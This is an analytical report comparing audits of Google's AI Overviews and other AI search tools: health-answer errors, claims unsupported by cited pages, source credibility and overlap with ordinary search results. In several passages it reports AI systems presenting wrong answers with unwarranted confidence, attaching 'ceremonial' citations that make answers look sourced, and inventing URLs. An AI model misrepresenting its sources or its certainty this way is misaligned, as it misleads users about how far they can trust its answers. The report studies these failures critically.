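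The liver-test examples were different because every number might have been accurate for somebody. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), Overviews about the normal range for liver blood tests gave many numbers with little context and did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with liver disease could therefore mistake an abnormal result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor.

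Google told The Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the material and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That could well be true of the liver figures, but the statement does not establish how many of the other instances were inaccurate or address the charities' specific objections about pancreatic cancer and pap tests.

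Google removed the overviews for two liver-test queries. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded queries could still bring one up, so the removals did not fix the underlying problem. When Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* repeated the search about vaginal cancer, the overview made the correct distinction about pap tests. Google may have corrected the answer, or the system may have produced a better one that time.

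The Guardian's examples show that serious health errors reached the results page, but not how common such errors were. Google's claim that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate could still be true despite these errors.

### Measurements since May 2026

No one has published an error rate for AI Overviews on general questions since Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026. Common Sense Media tested Google's AI features on children's accounts from 19 May to 1 July, using 280 of its prompts to check accuracy on recent events. It found that the same question could produce different answers from one search to the next, and that wrong answers were worded as confidently as right ones.

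Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University provide the best recent numbers, but only for health. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good answer should contain and often what it should not. GPT-4.1 used these schemes to mark Google's AI overviews.

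For 2,065 of the overviews, the marking scheme included a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. One advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. A more general check found no factually incorrect information in 93.4% of 861 overviews, but it seems to have missed a lot, since 28% of the overviews that passed it still made a claim that the physicians had specifically warned against.

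Neither number is an error rate for health searches as a whole. The 22.2% covers only questions for which physicians named a specific claim to look for, presumably because they expected some answers to make it, and this raises the rate. It amounts to about 458 overviews, or 13% of all 3,474 graded. The questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, although restricting the analysis to shorter, single questions did not change the main conclusions. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, which is reassuring about the grader but also means that doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets the standard.

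The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and stated errors for only 11%, so the score is not the share of statements that were true. The overviews handled emergencies well, advising care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

Surprisingly, overviews whose statements matched their cited pages were no more accurate than the others, and 320 overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write mainly from its training, or that the system may find citations after writing the answer. They add that the cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If Gemini is writing mainly from its training, giving it better pages would do little to make its health answers more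 accurate.

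## Claims that the cited pages do not support

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews. The Northwestern researchers suspect that Gemini sometimes writes an answer first and finds citations afterwards, which would produce some unsupported claims. The 11% figure can't confirm this, because a model working carefully from good pages would also make mistakes, but it is the best available guide to how far a reader can rely on the links.

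### How a citation fails

A cited page may contradict the claim it is cited for. This is the most serious failure, but anyone who opens the page and finds the relevant passage will see the conflict.

More often the page doesn't mention the claim. This is harder to detect, because the reader has to read the whole page to be sure the claim isn't there, and then check the other cited pages. A typical overview cites eight pages. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, reviewed chatbot answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. They call such links "ceremonial citations", because the links make an answer look well researched without supporting it. In one of the answers, to a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Six were irrelevant,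 including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

A model can even treat a source's lack of information about an event as evidence that the event did not happen. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject on GPB's website. It answered that, according to the website, he had not.

The cited pages may also disagree with each other, as they did about the date of *Good Grief*. If the model gives one date without mentioning the disagreement, the claim will look right or wrong depending on which link the reader opens.

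A link may also lead to a page that the claim didn't come from. The Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, how the Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News but linked to five pages, none of them CBC's. The claims may have had a real source, but a reader could not have found it from the answer.

### Why grounding does not prevent it

Grounding makes a sentence more likely to be faithful to its source but cannot guarantee it, partly because of how the source text reaches the model. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement. Software cuts the source texts into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieves the relevant chunks and passes them to the model.

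Splitting pages into chunks can itself cause errors. Suppose a page gives the adult dose of a medicine in one paragraph and warns in a later one that people with kidney disease need half as much. If the software retrieves only the first chunk, the model may write that the full dose suits all adults. The cited page contradicts that claim, but the model never received the warning. Google does not disclose how it divides pages, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens in AI Overviews.

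Even when the model has the right text, it may fill a gap in that text with something from its training. This could explain the claim that AXS had tickets for Coachella. AXS sells tickets to many events, so its name is a likely next word in a sentence about buying them.

### How Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims

The trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran in spring 2026 produced 7,583 overviews. The researchers downloaded the pages each overview cited and removed menus and footers to leave the main text. They skipped nine social platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, because automated software has trouble reading them.

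A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into atomic claims. In a separate step, it received the list of claims and the full text of all the cited pages, and gave each claim one of the five labels described earlier. Its instructions included a warning about swapped values, which are correct numbers matched to the wrong groups, as in the 2023 abortion answer.

Eighty overviews contained no checkable claims and another 12 cited only social media. That left 7,491 overviews with 98,020 claims, or about 13 each.

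| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page states it outright | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague: a reader could infer it | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted: no page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous: the pages conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. Claims that no page mentions are about 2.6 times as common as claims that a page contradicts.

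Two people then labelled 100 of the claims, 20 from each category, and agreed with Grok on 98. They confirmed all 60 claims that Grok had marked as unsupported, so Grok seems to rarely mark a supported claim as unsupported, given the text it had. Both of its mistakes were among the claims it had marked as supported, where it overstated the support.

Those two mistakes could matter more than they seem to, because one was among the 20 "clear" claims, a very small sample of a category with nearly 83,000. If one in 20 of the claims that Grok passed were unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15%, but it wouldn't change if Grok had only misclassified a vague claim as clear.

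The audit also leaves out recommendations, instructions and opinions, which Grok was told to skip because they are not facts that a page can confirm. This is reasonable, but the advice to pancreatic cancer patients to avoid high-fat foods, which The Guardian reported, would probably not have counted as a claim. Health had the best support of any category, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews and excludes advice, which is much of what people want from a health answer.

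### How much lower the true rate could be

Some of the 11% is due to flaws in the audit rather than to Google. The largest flaw is that the software skipped some social media pages. About 60% of the claims labelled "omitted" or "incorrect" were in overviews that cited at least one skipped page, which might have supported them. If the skipped pages did so in every case, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

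That assumption favors Google too much, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It also conflicts with their labels. A claim that a cited page contradicts and an unread Facebook post supports should be labeled "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. If the unread posts support only the omitted claims, the minimum is about 6.7%. Even that figure assumes that every omitted claim appears in a post nobody checked.

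Pages that change quickly, such as weather forecasts, cause a smaller error. In the Climate category, which consists mostly of weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims. School closures caused the same problem in Jobs & Education, where support rose from 77% to 88% once the researchers removed 12 overviews. The effect on the total is small because Climate supplied only 128 overviews. If they were of average length, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of unsupported claims from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

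Xu and colleagues call 9.6%, the combined share of omitted and incorrect claims, a "conservative ceiling" on the real problem. The download problems support that description, but Grok's mistakes lowered the figure, and nobody checked the facts it missed when it split the overviews into claims. A reasonable estimate is that between 5% and 15% of the factual claims in these overviews lacked support, with 11% as a middle figure.

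The searches were also unusual, because they came from Google's lists of trending queries and just over half were about sport. Many popular queries appeared on several days, but giving every distinct query equal weight changed the share of supported claims by only 0.14 percentage points. That check doesn't cover searches that never trend, such as a question about an odd noise from a boiler.

### Why the failures cluster

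An average of 11% could mean that nearly every overview has a claim or two without support, or that some overviews are very bad and the rest are fine. A simple calculation helps to tell these apart. Suppose every overview has 13 claims and each claim has an 89% chance of support, regardless of the others. The chance that all 13 have support is then

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

so about 22% of overviews would be fully supported. In fact 41.9% were, or 3,141 of the 7,491. Unsupported claims therefore seem to gather in particular overviews.

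The comparison overstates the clustering because overviews vary a lot in length. The longest had 64 claims, while others had only a few, and a short overview can easily be fully supported by chance. If half of the overviews had four claims and the other half had 22, the average would still be 13, but 35% would be fully supported without any clustering. Differences in length could therefore explain a good part of the gap.

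The worst overviews are better evidence that unsupported claims cluster in particular overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and 64 of those had no supported claims at all. If every overview had 13 claims and each claim failed independently, only one or two of the 7,491 overviews would fall below half. Short overviews fall below half more easily, but it would take nearly 1,900 overviews with a single claim each to produce 205 by chance, which is hard to believe when the median overview had 12 claims.

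One would expect clustering if a single mistake can spoil a whole answer. If the system retrieves pages about the wrong person, every sentence about that person may lack support. Some of the clustering also comes from the audit itself. When a forecast changes, all the temperatures in a weather overview stop matching the cited page at once. When an overview rests mainly on a Facebook page that the audit's software can't read, most of its claims will seem unsupported.

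The 4,350 overviews with at least one unsupported claim had about 2.5 such claims on average, so a reader who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to distrust the rest of the overview. In 62% of all overviews, however, at least nine-tenths of the claims had support.

### Why Oumi found a third

Oumi found a 33% rate of unsupported claims, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found a month or two later. Three differences between the studies probably explain most of the gap.

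Oumi used obscure trivia questions, which often have few good pages to cite, while trending searches are about events that many news sites have just covered. Oumi also checked claims against the linked passages rather than whole pages.

The last difference is the size of a claim. Oumi counted about three claims per overview, against 13 in the other audit. Trivia questions may get shorter answers, but Oumi also seems to have used larger units, since Webb describes a check of whether the sources supported "each sentence". A sentence lacks support if any fact in it does, so a sentence with three facts, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, will fail about 30% of the time. The two rates could therefore differ widely even if the overviews were equally good.

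The share of overviews with full support avoids this problem, because how the checker divides an overview doesn't change whether it has an unsupported part. The two audits nearly agree on this share. Xu and colleagues found full support in 41.9% of overviews. In Oumi's test, 39% were both correct and fully supported, and counting every incorrect overview as fully supported would raise the total to only 48%.

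Some of this agreement may be luck, because Oumi's harder questions and narrower passages should have lowered its figure, while shorter answers would have raised it. To find out, someone would have to run both checkers on the same overviews, which nobody has done. For now, the answer-level figures suggest that the two audits conflict less than their headlines do.

### Tests of other AI systems

Researchers had found citation failures in other systems before either audit of AI Overviews. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 publishers. It gave the tools an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation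 Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review the following month, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and it sometimes named the right article but invented its URL. Some tools also cited copies of articles. ChatGPT, for example, linked to a Yahoo News version of a USA Today article. The copy would presumably support the claim, but citing it credits the wrong publisher.

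This test measured whether a tool could find the source of a quotation, not whether a cited page supports an answer. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so often the best response would have been to decline to answer. CJR acknowledges that people may not normally search this way and that it ran each query only once. Aral and colleagues omit these details when they write that AI search engines "cite incorrect news sources 60% of the time", which sounds like a rate for ordinary answers.

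Invented web addresses seem to be rare in AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues got text from more than 99% of the pages they tried to download, which they could not have done if many of the links were broken.

The EBU study, which the BBC helped to lead, came out in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June. They rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. That figure includes claims that the cited source did not support, but also answers with no sources and attributions that nobody could verify.

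Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, like the ones about CBC News.

The wording of the questions may have made this worse. Each question began by asking for the broadcaster's own material, as in "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to its pages. Few ordinary users make such a request. The journalists were also judging how the chatbots treated their own employers, who are campaigning for more prominent links to their work. That doesn't make their examples wrong, but it is a reason to get a second opinion on what counts as "significant".

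The 72% figure also does not apply to AI Overviews, although both products use Gemini models. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one link, as did more than 90% of the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded.

The third test, a 2025 audit by Kevin Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications*, compared language models' medical answers with the sources they cited. According to Aral and colleagues, about 30% of the individual claims from a top system had no support, and nearly half of its answers lacked full support. Clinicians validated the results.

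Aral and colleagues also report that between 50% and 90% of "response statements" in the audit lacked full support. This range probably refers to whole answers, because the top system's figure for individual claims, 30%, is well below it, while its figure for answers, "nearly half", is close to the bottom. Xu and colleagues repeat the wording, so a reader of either paper could easily conclude that most individual statements had no support.

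### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These results do not establish that AI Overviews are the most reliable system and the tools the Tow Center tested are the least reliable.

| Test and date of answers | Task | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR, February 2025 | Find the article an excerpt came from | Incorrect answers from eight tools | Over 60% |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Answer news questions using a named broadcaster | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
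| Wu and colleagues, published 2025 | Answer medical questions | Unsupported claims from a top system | About 30% |
| Webb, February 2026 | Answer hard trivia questions | Claims unsupported by the linked passages | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Answer trending searches | Claims unsupported by the full cited pages | 11% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, and the percentages measure different things. A long answer with one seriously misattributed claim out of 13 could count as a failure for the EBU, but would add only one unsupported claim to a total like that of Xu and colleagues. Even within the audit by Xu and colleagues, the result depends on what is counted. Across the same 7,491 overviews, 11% of claims lacked support, 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, and fewer than 3% of overviews were mostly unsupported.

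The test dates also matter because these systems can change quickly. When the BBC repeated its part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51% to 37% within months. A system tested in early 2025 may have improved a great deal or been replaced by the time Xu and colleagues tested Google's in 2026.

Comparisons within one test are safer. The EBU's journalists put the same questions to all four chatbots in the same weeks, so Gemini did handle that task worse than the others. It is much less certain that Gemini would also have done worse on questions without the request for a named broadcaster.

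### Good sources do not ensure faithful answers

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites an overview cites is largely independent of whether they support its claims.

This makes sense because a site's reputation reflects its own work, and whether a page supports a claim depends on how the model uses the page. A model can drop a qualification from a Reuters report as easily as from a blog post.

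This finding is limited because the credibility score rates whole websites, not individual pages, and covered only 60% of the cited links. The researchers could have missed a modest relationship. Xu and colleagues also observe that support tends to be highest for topics with plenty of authoritative writing, such as health, politics and science. Good material on a topic may therefore help the model, even if the reputation of the sites it cites does not.

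If the finding holds, most of Google's unsupported claims would remain even if it replaced every weak source with a strong one. Reducing them would require changing how the model writes or how the system attaches links. Google would also need better sources, because even a perfectly faithful model would repeat what a bad page says.

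## Which sources are chosen, and compared with what

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility websites than ordinary search does, while Xu and colleagues found that they cite more credible ones. Both findings can be right, because the two teams seem to have compared the citations with different things.

### Biased compared with what?

A list of sources can only be biased relative to some other list, real or ideal. Suppose an AI overview about back pain cites a hospital, two commercial health sites and a physiotherapist's YouTube channel. If the top ordinary search result is a national health service, the overview's sources are worse than the page most people would have opened. If the other results on the first page are mostly forum threads and videos, the overview's sources are better than the first page as a whole. A specialist might think all four are out of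 date. If specialists disagree about surgery but all four sources advise against it, the list is one-sided even if each source is reputable.

The right standard depends on what one wants to know. The first few results are the best guide to what a searcher would otherwise have read. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rarely look past the tenth result and often not past the third. The whole first page represents everything Google offered. But Google chose those results too, so comparing an AI answer's sources with either set can't establish whether the sources are good. Expert judgement comes closer, but it is expensive and works best where experts agree. For disputed questions, the range of informed opinion matters most, but using it as a standard requires deciding which opinions count as informed, which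 none of the main audits tried to do.

The choice of standard also matters for political slant. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite fewer left-leaning sites, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than ordinary Google search. This shift could be a correction if Google's ordinary results leaned left to begin with, but the study can't establish whether it is. The study's "center" group also includes sites rated as pro-science, so part of the shift may not be political.

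### Measuring overlap

The simplest comparison ignores quality and counts the pages that two lists share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

J = shared pages ÷ (pages on list A + pages on list B − shared pages)

Suppose an overview cites five pages, the first page of results has eight links, and two pages are on both lists. There are 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 different pages, so the Jaccard index is J = 2/11, or about 0.18. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

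Grossman and colleagues also found an average overlap of 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary first-page results, across 7,439 queries in December 2025. The overlap ranged from 0.08 for product searches to 0.24 for debate questions. Both lists had about nine entries, so a score of 0.18 means that they shared nearly three pages, or about 30% of each list, not 18%.

Jaccard similarity also falls when one list is much longer than the other. If the first page had 30 links and the overview cited just five of them, J would be only 5/30, or 0.17, even though every cited source was on the first page.

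In the health study by Agnoli and colleagues, the overlap between AI overviews and ordinary search results depends heavily on how it is measured. The overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results, but only 27% of the pages they cited were among those top five. The Jaccard similarity of the pooled lists is about 0.20. All three figures are calculated from the same 6,412 shared pages.

Counting websites instead of pages raises the overlap, because an overview may cite a different page from the same site. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results, and 52% were outside its first ten links. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries on politics, science, shopping and other subjects in September 2025, and found that 53% of cited websites were outside the top ten ordinary results and 27% were outside the top 100. These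 findings are surprisingly close, given how different the queries were. They suggest that about a quarter of the cited websites reach the overview by some route other than the ordinary ranking for the user's query, probably query fan-out.

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, these extra websites had slightly higher credibility scores, where ratings existed, than the websites that were also on the first page. Only 3.4% of the links to the extra websites led to social platforms, compared with 18.5% of the links to websites that were also on the first page.

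Low overlap is evidence that results differ, but it is not by itself evidence of bias. Grossman and colleagues also used rank-biased overlap, a similar measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. Overviews scored 0.23 against Google's ordinary results. In a smaller test of 100 queries, Bing's ordinary results scored only 0.14 against Google's, and few people would call Bing biased for that reason.

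### Credibility scores and their gaps

To judge the quality of many sources, auditors look up each cited website in a list of credibility scores. Xu and colleagues used PC1, which combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites into the one number that best captures what they have in common. PC1 runs from 0 to 1 and covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

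The other two teams used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates more than 9,200 media sources. Its rating for factual reporting is based 40% on failed fact checks, 25% on the quality of sourcing, 25% on transparency, and 10% on one-sidedness.

Both lists mainly rate news and media sites, but people search for many other things too. PC1 has no score for nfl.com, for example, which is presumably an excellent source for an American football schedule. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, PC1 covered 60.4% of the links in overviews and 48.6% of those on the first page. MBFC covered about half of the sources that Grossman and colleagues collected on politicians. In the study by Aral and colleagues, MBFC covered 18.7% of the sites in overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results, so their finding about credibility leaves out about four-fifths of the sources. The unrated sites could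 be better or worse than the rated ones.

A score for a whole website is also crude. A hospital's Facebook page and a satirist's would normally both get 0.407.

### Three studies side by side

| Study | Queries and dates | Compared with | Result for overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 older queries, mostly questions, from up to 243 countries, October 2024 to November 2025 | First page of ordinary results | More low-credibility sites |
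| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about US politicians, late 2025 | First page, usually about nine results | 11.4% questionable sources, against 10.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches, March–April 2026 | First page, about 32 links | Credibility of 0.732, against 0.611 |
| Xu and colleagues | The same searches | Top result only | Credibility of 0.740, against 0.777 |

The differences vary a lot in size, and the one for politicians is tiny, at 0.8 percentage points. If those overviews cited about nine pages each and MBFC rated half of them, that is one extra questionable source in about every 27 overviews. "Questionable" here includes sites of medium credibility. Low-credibility sites made up only 0.5% of the rated sources in overviews and 0.2% in ordinary results. Aral and colleagues also merged the medium and low groups, but they call the combined group "low credibility",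 which makes the medium-credibility sites sound worse than they are.

The choice of comparison set best explains the disagreement, because changing it reverses the result within a single study. Xu and colleagues compared the average credibility of each overview's sources with that of the first one, three, five or ten links on the same results page, and then with that of all the links on the page.

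| Links compared | Overviews | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The scores for overviews change slightly because not every query had a rated link in each group. The 0.732 and 0.611 in the earlier table pool all the links from all the queries.)

The overviews barely change from row to row, but the ordinary links get much worse further down the page. Of all the first-page links, 49.9% led to social platforms. The page had about 32 links, compared with nine in the other American study. Xu and colleagues captured every link on the page, and the extra ones presumably include the videos and social posts that Google displays among its ranked results. Aral and colleagues collected their results through the same commercial service as Grossman and colleagues,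 so they probably had the shorter list too.

The switch from MBFC to PC1 ratings does not explain why Xu and colleagues' result reversed the earlier finding. They present PC1's finer scale as a reason to revisit that finding, but the overviews still scored higher when they repeated their analysis with MBFC's factuality ratings.

The gap depends more on which websites the ratings cover. In two further checks, Xu and colleagues kept only the sites that both PC1 and another list had rated. PC1's gap in favor of overviews fell from more than 0.1 to 0.008 in one check and 0.005 in the other. One of those lists, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant gap. The most likely reason is that these lists leave out the big social platforms. If so, the large gap on the full page mostly reflects how many social media links Google puts there, and overviews and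 ordinary results draw on news sites of about the same quality.

The query sample probably matters too, because trending searches are about events of the day, when Google's first page fills up with posts and clips. An older question like "what causes typhoid fever" would bring up more encyclopedias and medical sites, which are harder for the overviews to outscore. The sample's mix of topics is a less likely explanation. More than half of the trending searches were about sport, but the overviews scored higher than the full page in all 19 categories, and significantly so in 16.

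Google's model changes could also have improved the sources between 2024 and 2026. The evidence for this is weak because no team ran the same queries against the same standard throughout that period. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues again found weaker sources in overviews than in the top five results.

### Health sources by expert criteria

Agnoli and colleagues came closest to using expert judgement as the standard. They scored pages on six yes-or-no criteria adapted from two established checklists for medical information. These included whether a page gave its author's credentials, references, dates and funding, and whether it was described as a supplement to a doctor, not a replacement. The pages cited in overviews scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of the six criteria. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less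 on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

These criteria measure how openly a page presents its evidence, so a page can meet all six and still be wrong. Government and academic publishers automatically meet the authority criterion, so citing fewer of them tends to lower that score regardless of what their pages contain. Software did the scoring and agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgements. Still, Google's ordinary ranking is supposed to favor reliable institutions on health, and the overviews favored them less.

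Agnoli and colleagues found that 6.4% of overviews for low-risk health questions cited no sources, compared with 17.6% of those for high-risk questions, which include emergencies. Overviews for longer questions also lacked citations more often.

### Popular sites or obscure ones?

Studies also conflict on whether overviews favor popular websites. Aral and colleagues report that overviews link more often than ordinary search to the 1,000 most popular websites and less often to the rest, and they worry that small publishers will lose readers. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews favor less popular sites. Kirsten and colleagues found the same, with 34% of the websites in overviews among the 1,000 most visited, against 38% in ordinary results.

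The overall difference between ordinary results and AI overviews in their use of top websites is small enough that a change of method could reverse it. In the data from Grossman and colleagues, 37.8% of ordinary results came from the top 1,000 websites, only 1.3 percentage points more than in overviews. The gap was much wider for the source in first place, at 52.7% for ordinary results and 40.0% for overviews.

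The teams also measured popularity differently. Aral and colleagues used a ranking from Cisco, a network equipment company, based on how often devices look up a site's address. Apps do this in the background, so a high rank doesn't always mean many people visit the site. Grossman and colleagues used Tranco, a ranking designed for academic research. Location may matter too, because a search from a small country may bring up local websites in the ordinary results while an overview in English cites global ones. Most of the 243 countries in the first study are small, whereas the other two teams searched mainly from the United States.

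In the supplement from Aral and colleagues, 23.3% of the sites in overviews fall outside Cisco's top million, against 21.2% of those in ordinary results. Taken alone, these figures would mean that overviews cite a slightly larger share of very obscure sites, the opposite of the headline finding. The two results can be reconciled if the headline figure averages the shares query by query while the supplement pools all the sites, but the conclusion then depends on which averaging method is used.

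For American users, overviews seem to lean slightly towards less popular sites, especially in the most prominent position. The audit by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, since the five most common websites supplied 47% of first-page links but only 20% of overview citations.

A site with few visitors may still be an excellent source, as a specialist medical society's can be. Grossman and colleagues' more worrying finding is that overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational sites, even after allowing for popularity. But official sites are not always the best source. When the researchers asked what individual politicians were known for, overviews cited congress.gov less often, and The New York Times, Politico and AP News more often. A newspaper is arguably a better source for that question, although Congress's website is the authority on how a member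 voted.

### Google's own sites and social media

Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cite google.com and YouTube, which Google owns, more often than ordinary search does. Google earns advertising money from YouTube, so it has an interest in sending people there. The study can't show whether that interest explains the extra citations, since a video may sometimes be the most useful source.

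YouTube was also the most cited website in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with 5.5% of all citations. Facebook and Instagram had about 3.7% each and Reddit 0.9%. Together with seven less cited platforms, they supplied 14.2% of the links in overviews. Their share ranged from about 9% for climate to 29% for beauty and fashion. This is far below their 49.9% share of links on the full first page, but some earlier research cited by Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews use more user-generated content than ordinary results. The length of the "first page" could also explain this conflict.

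A platform's share of the links may overstate its share of the answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an audit by Huang and colleagues of five AI search systems on 11,000 real queries. In Google's overviews, social media contributed less to the text than its share of the citations suggests. Across the systems, Wikipedia was the most cited site and contributed more to the text than its share of the citations suggests. These are averages, however, and a single Facebook post seems to have supplied the false winner of the Paul–Joshua fight.

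### Sites that block Google's AI crawler

Some websites are missing from AI answers partly because of their owners' choices. Site owners can add an instruction called Google-Extended to the file that sets rules for automated visitors. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes it as a way for sites to manage how their content is used to train Gemini. According to Grossman and colleagues, the instruction also stops the Gemini chatbot from citing a site, but AI Overviews can still use the site.

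As expected, the chatbot's model never cited 21 popular publishers that block Google-Extended, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature. Surprisingly, AI Overviews also cited sites that block it less often than ordinary search did, even after Grossman and colleagues allowed for each site's popularity and subject.

This could mean that the instruction does affect Google's retrieval for overviews. Alternatively, publishers that object to AI training may also have paywalls, or may limit the snippets that Google can show, which restricts overviews as well. The analysis did not adjust for either, so it is uncertain whether a publisher that removed the block would get more citations.

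Publishers have since gained a more direct control, a switch in Google's Search Console that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google announced it in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* and promised that using it would not affect the site's ranking elsewhere in Search. Previously, leaving the AI features meant losing visibility in ordinary results, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026). The switch arrived on 3 June 2026, the day Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on Google. It began with site owners in the UK, but Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK* mentions reports of it from other countries, including the United States.

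The three audits in the table above predate the switch. In later data, a newspaper may be missing from an overview because Google's system didn't select it or because the newspaper opted out. A researcher who can't tell which happened could easily mistake a publisher's decision for a bias in the model.

### The same search, different sources

The sources also vary between identical searches. Grossman and colleagues sent each of 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device. The average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of sources was 0.66 for overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. With nine sources in each list, that is about seven shared pages for overviews and eight for ordinary results. The overlap of 0.18 between overviews and ordinary search should therefore be compared with a realistic maximum of about 0.66, not 1. The gap is still too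 large for chance alone to explain.

Trivial changes made the overviews diverge further. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered the similarity to 0.55 for overviews and 0.69 for ordinary results. Compared with running two identical searches, cosmetic edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark lowered rank-biased overlap from 0.69 to 0.49 for overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary results. When the sources changed more, the wording of the overview tended to change more too (correlation 0.62).

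When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after two months, only 18% of the web pages in AI overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary results. Some change is healthy, because new pages appear and old ones go out of date, but ordinary search covers the same changing web and was much steadier.

A single overview therefore cannot demonstrate bias, which only becomes visible over many searches. If a weak source appears in one search and a good one in the next, the problem is inconsistency rather than bias.

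### Where the selection happens

Google hides the steps that produce an overview's citations, but Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed some of these steps in other products. They sent 651 questions about US home internet service to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, 13 times over 11 days, through the companies' developer interfaces. For ChatGPT, the interface shows the searches the model writes, the ranked list of pages those searches return, and the pages the model cites.

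All 22,315 links that ChatGPT cited were to pages its own search had retrieved. For a typical question, the search returned 26 pages and the model cited three. The model mostly followed the order of the search results, citing 44% of the pages ranked first, 12% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and under 4% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Most of the selection therefore happened before the model began to write.

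Chen and Koudas then tried to explain why ChatGPT cites some pages of a website much more often than others. How often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page and how highly it ranked the page accounted for 32% of the variation. The measured features of the page itself, such as its length, its headings and how well it matched the questions, together accounted for only 2.8%. In a second set of questions, about business software, the figures were 30% and 10%, but this set covered far fewer pages and the difference was not statistically significant.

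Retrieval depends in turn on the searches the model writes. ChatGPT wrote about four for each question and worded them differently each time, so two runs on the same day shared under 3% of their searches. The pages it cited overlapped by 15%. This may partly explain why Google's overviews are also unstable, since Google generates sub-queries too.

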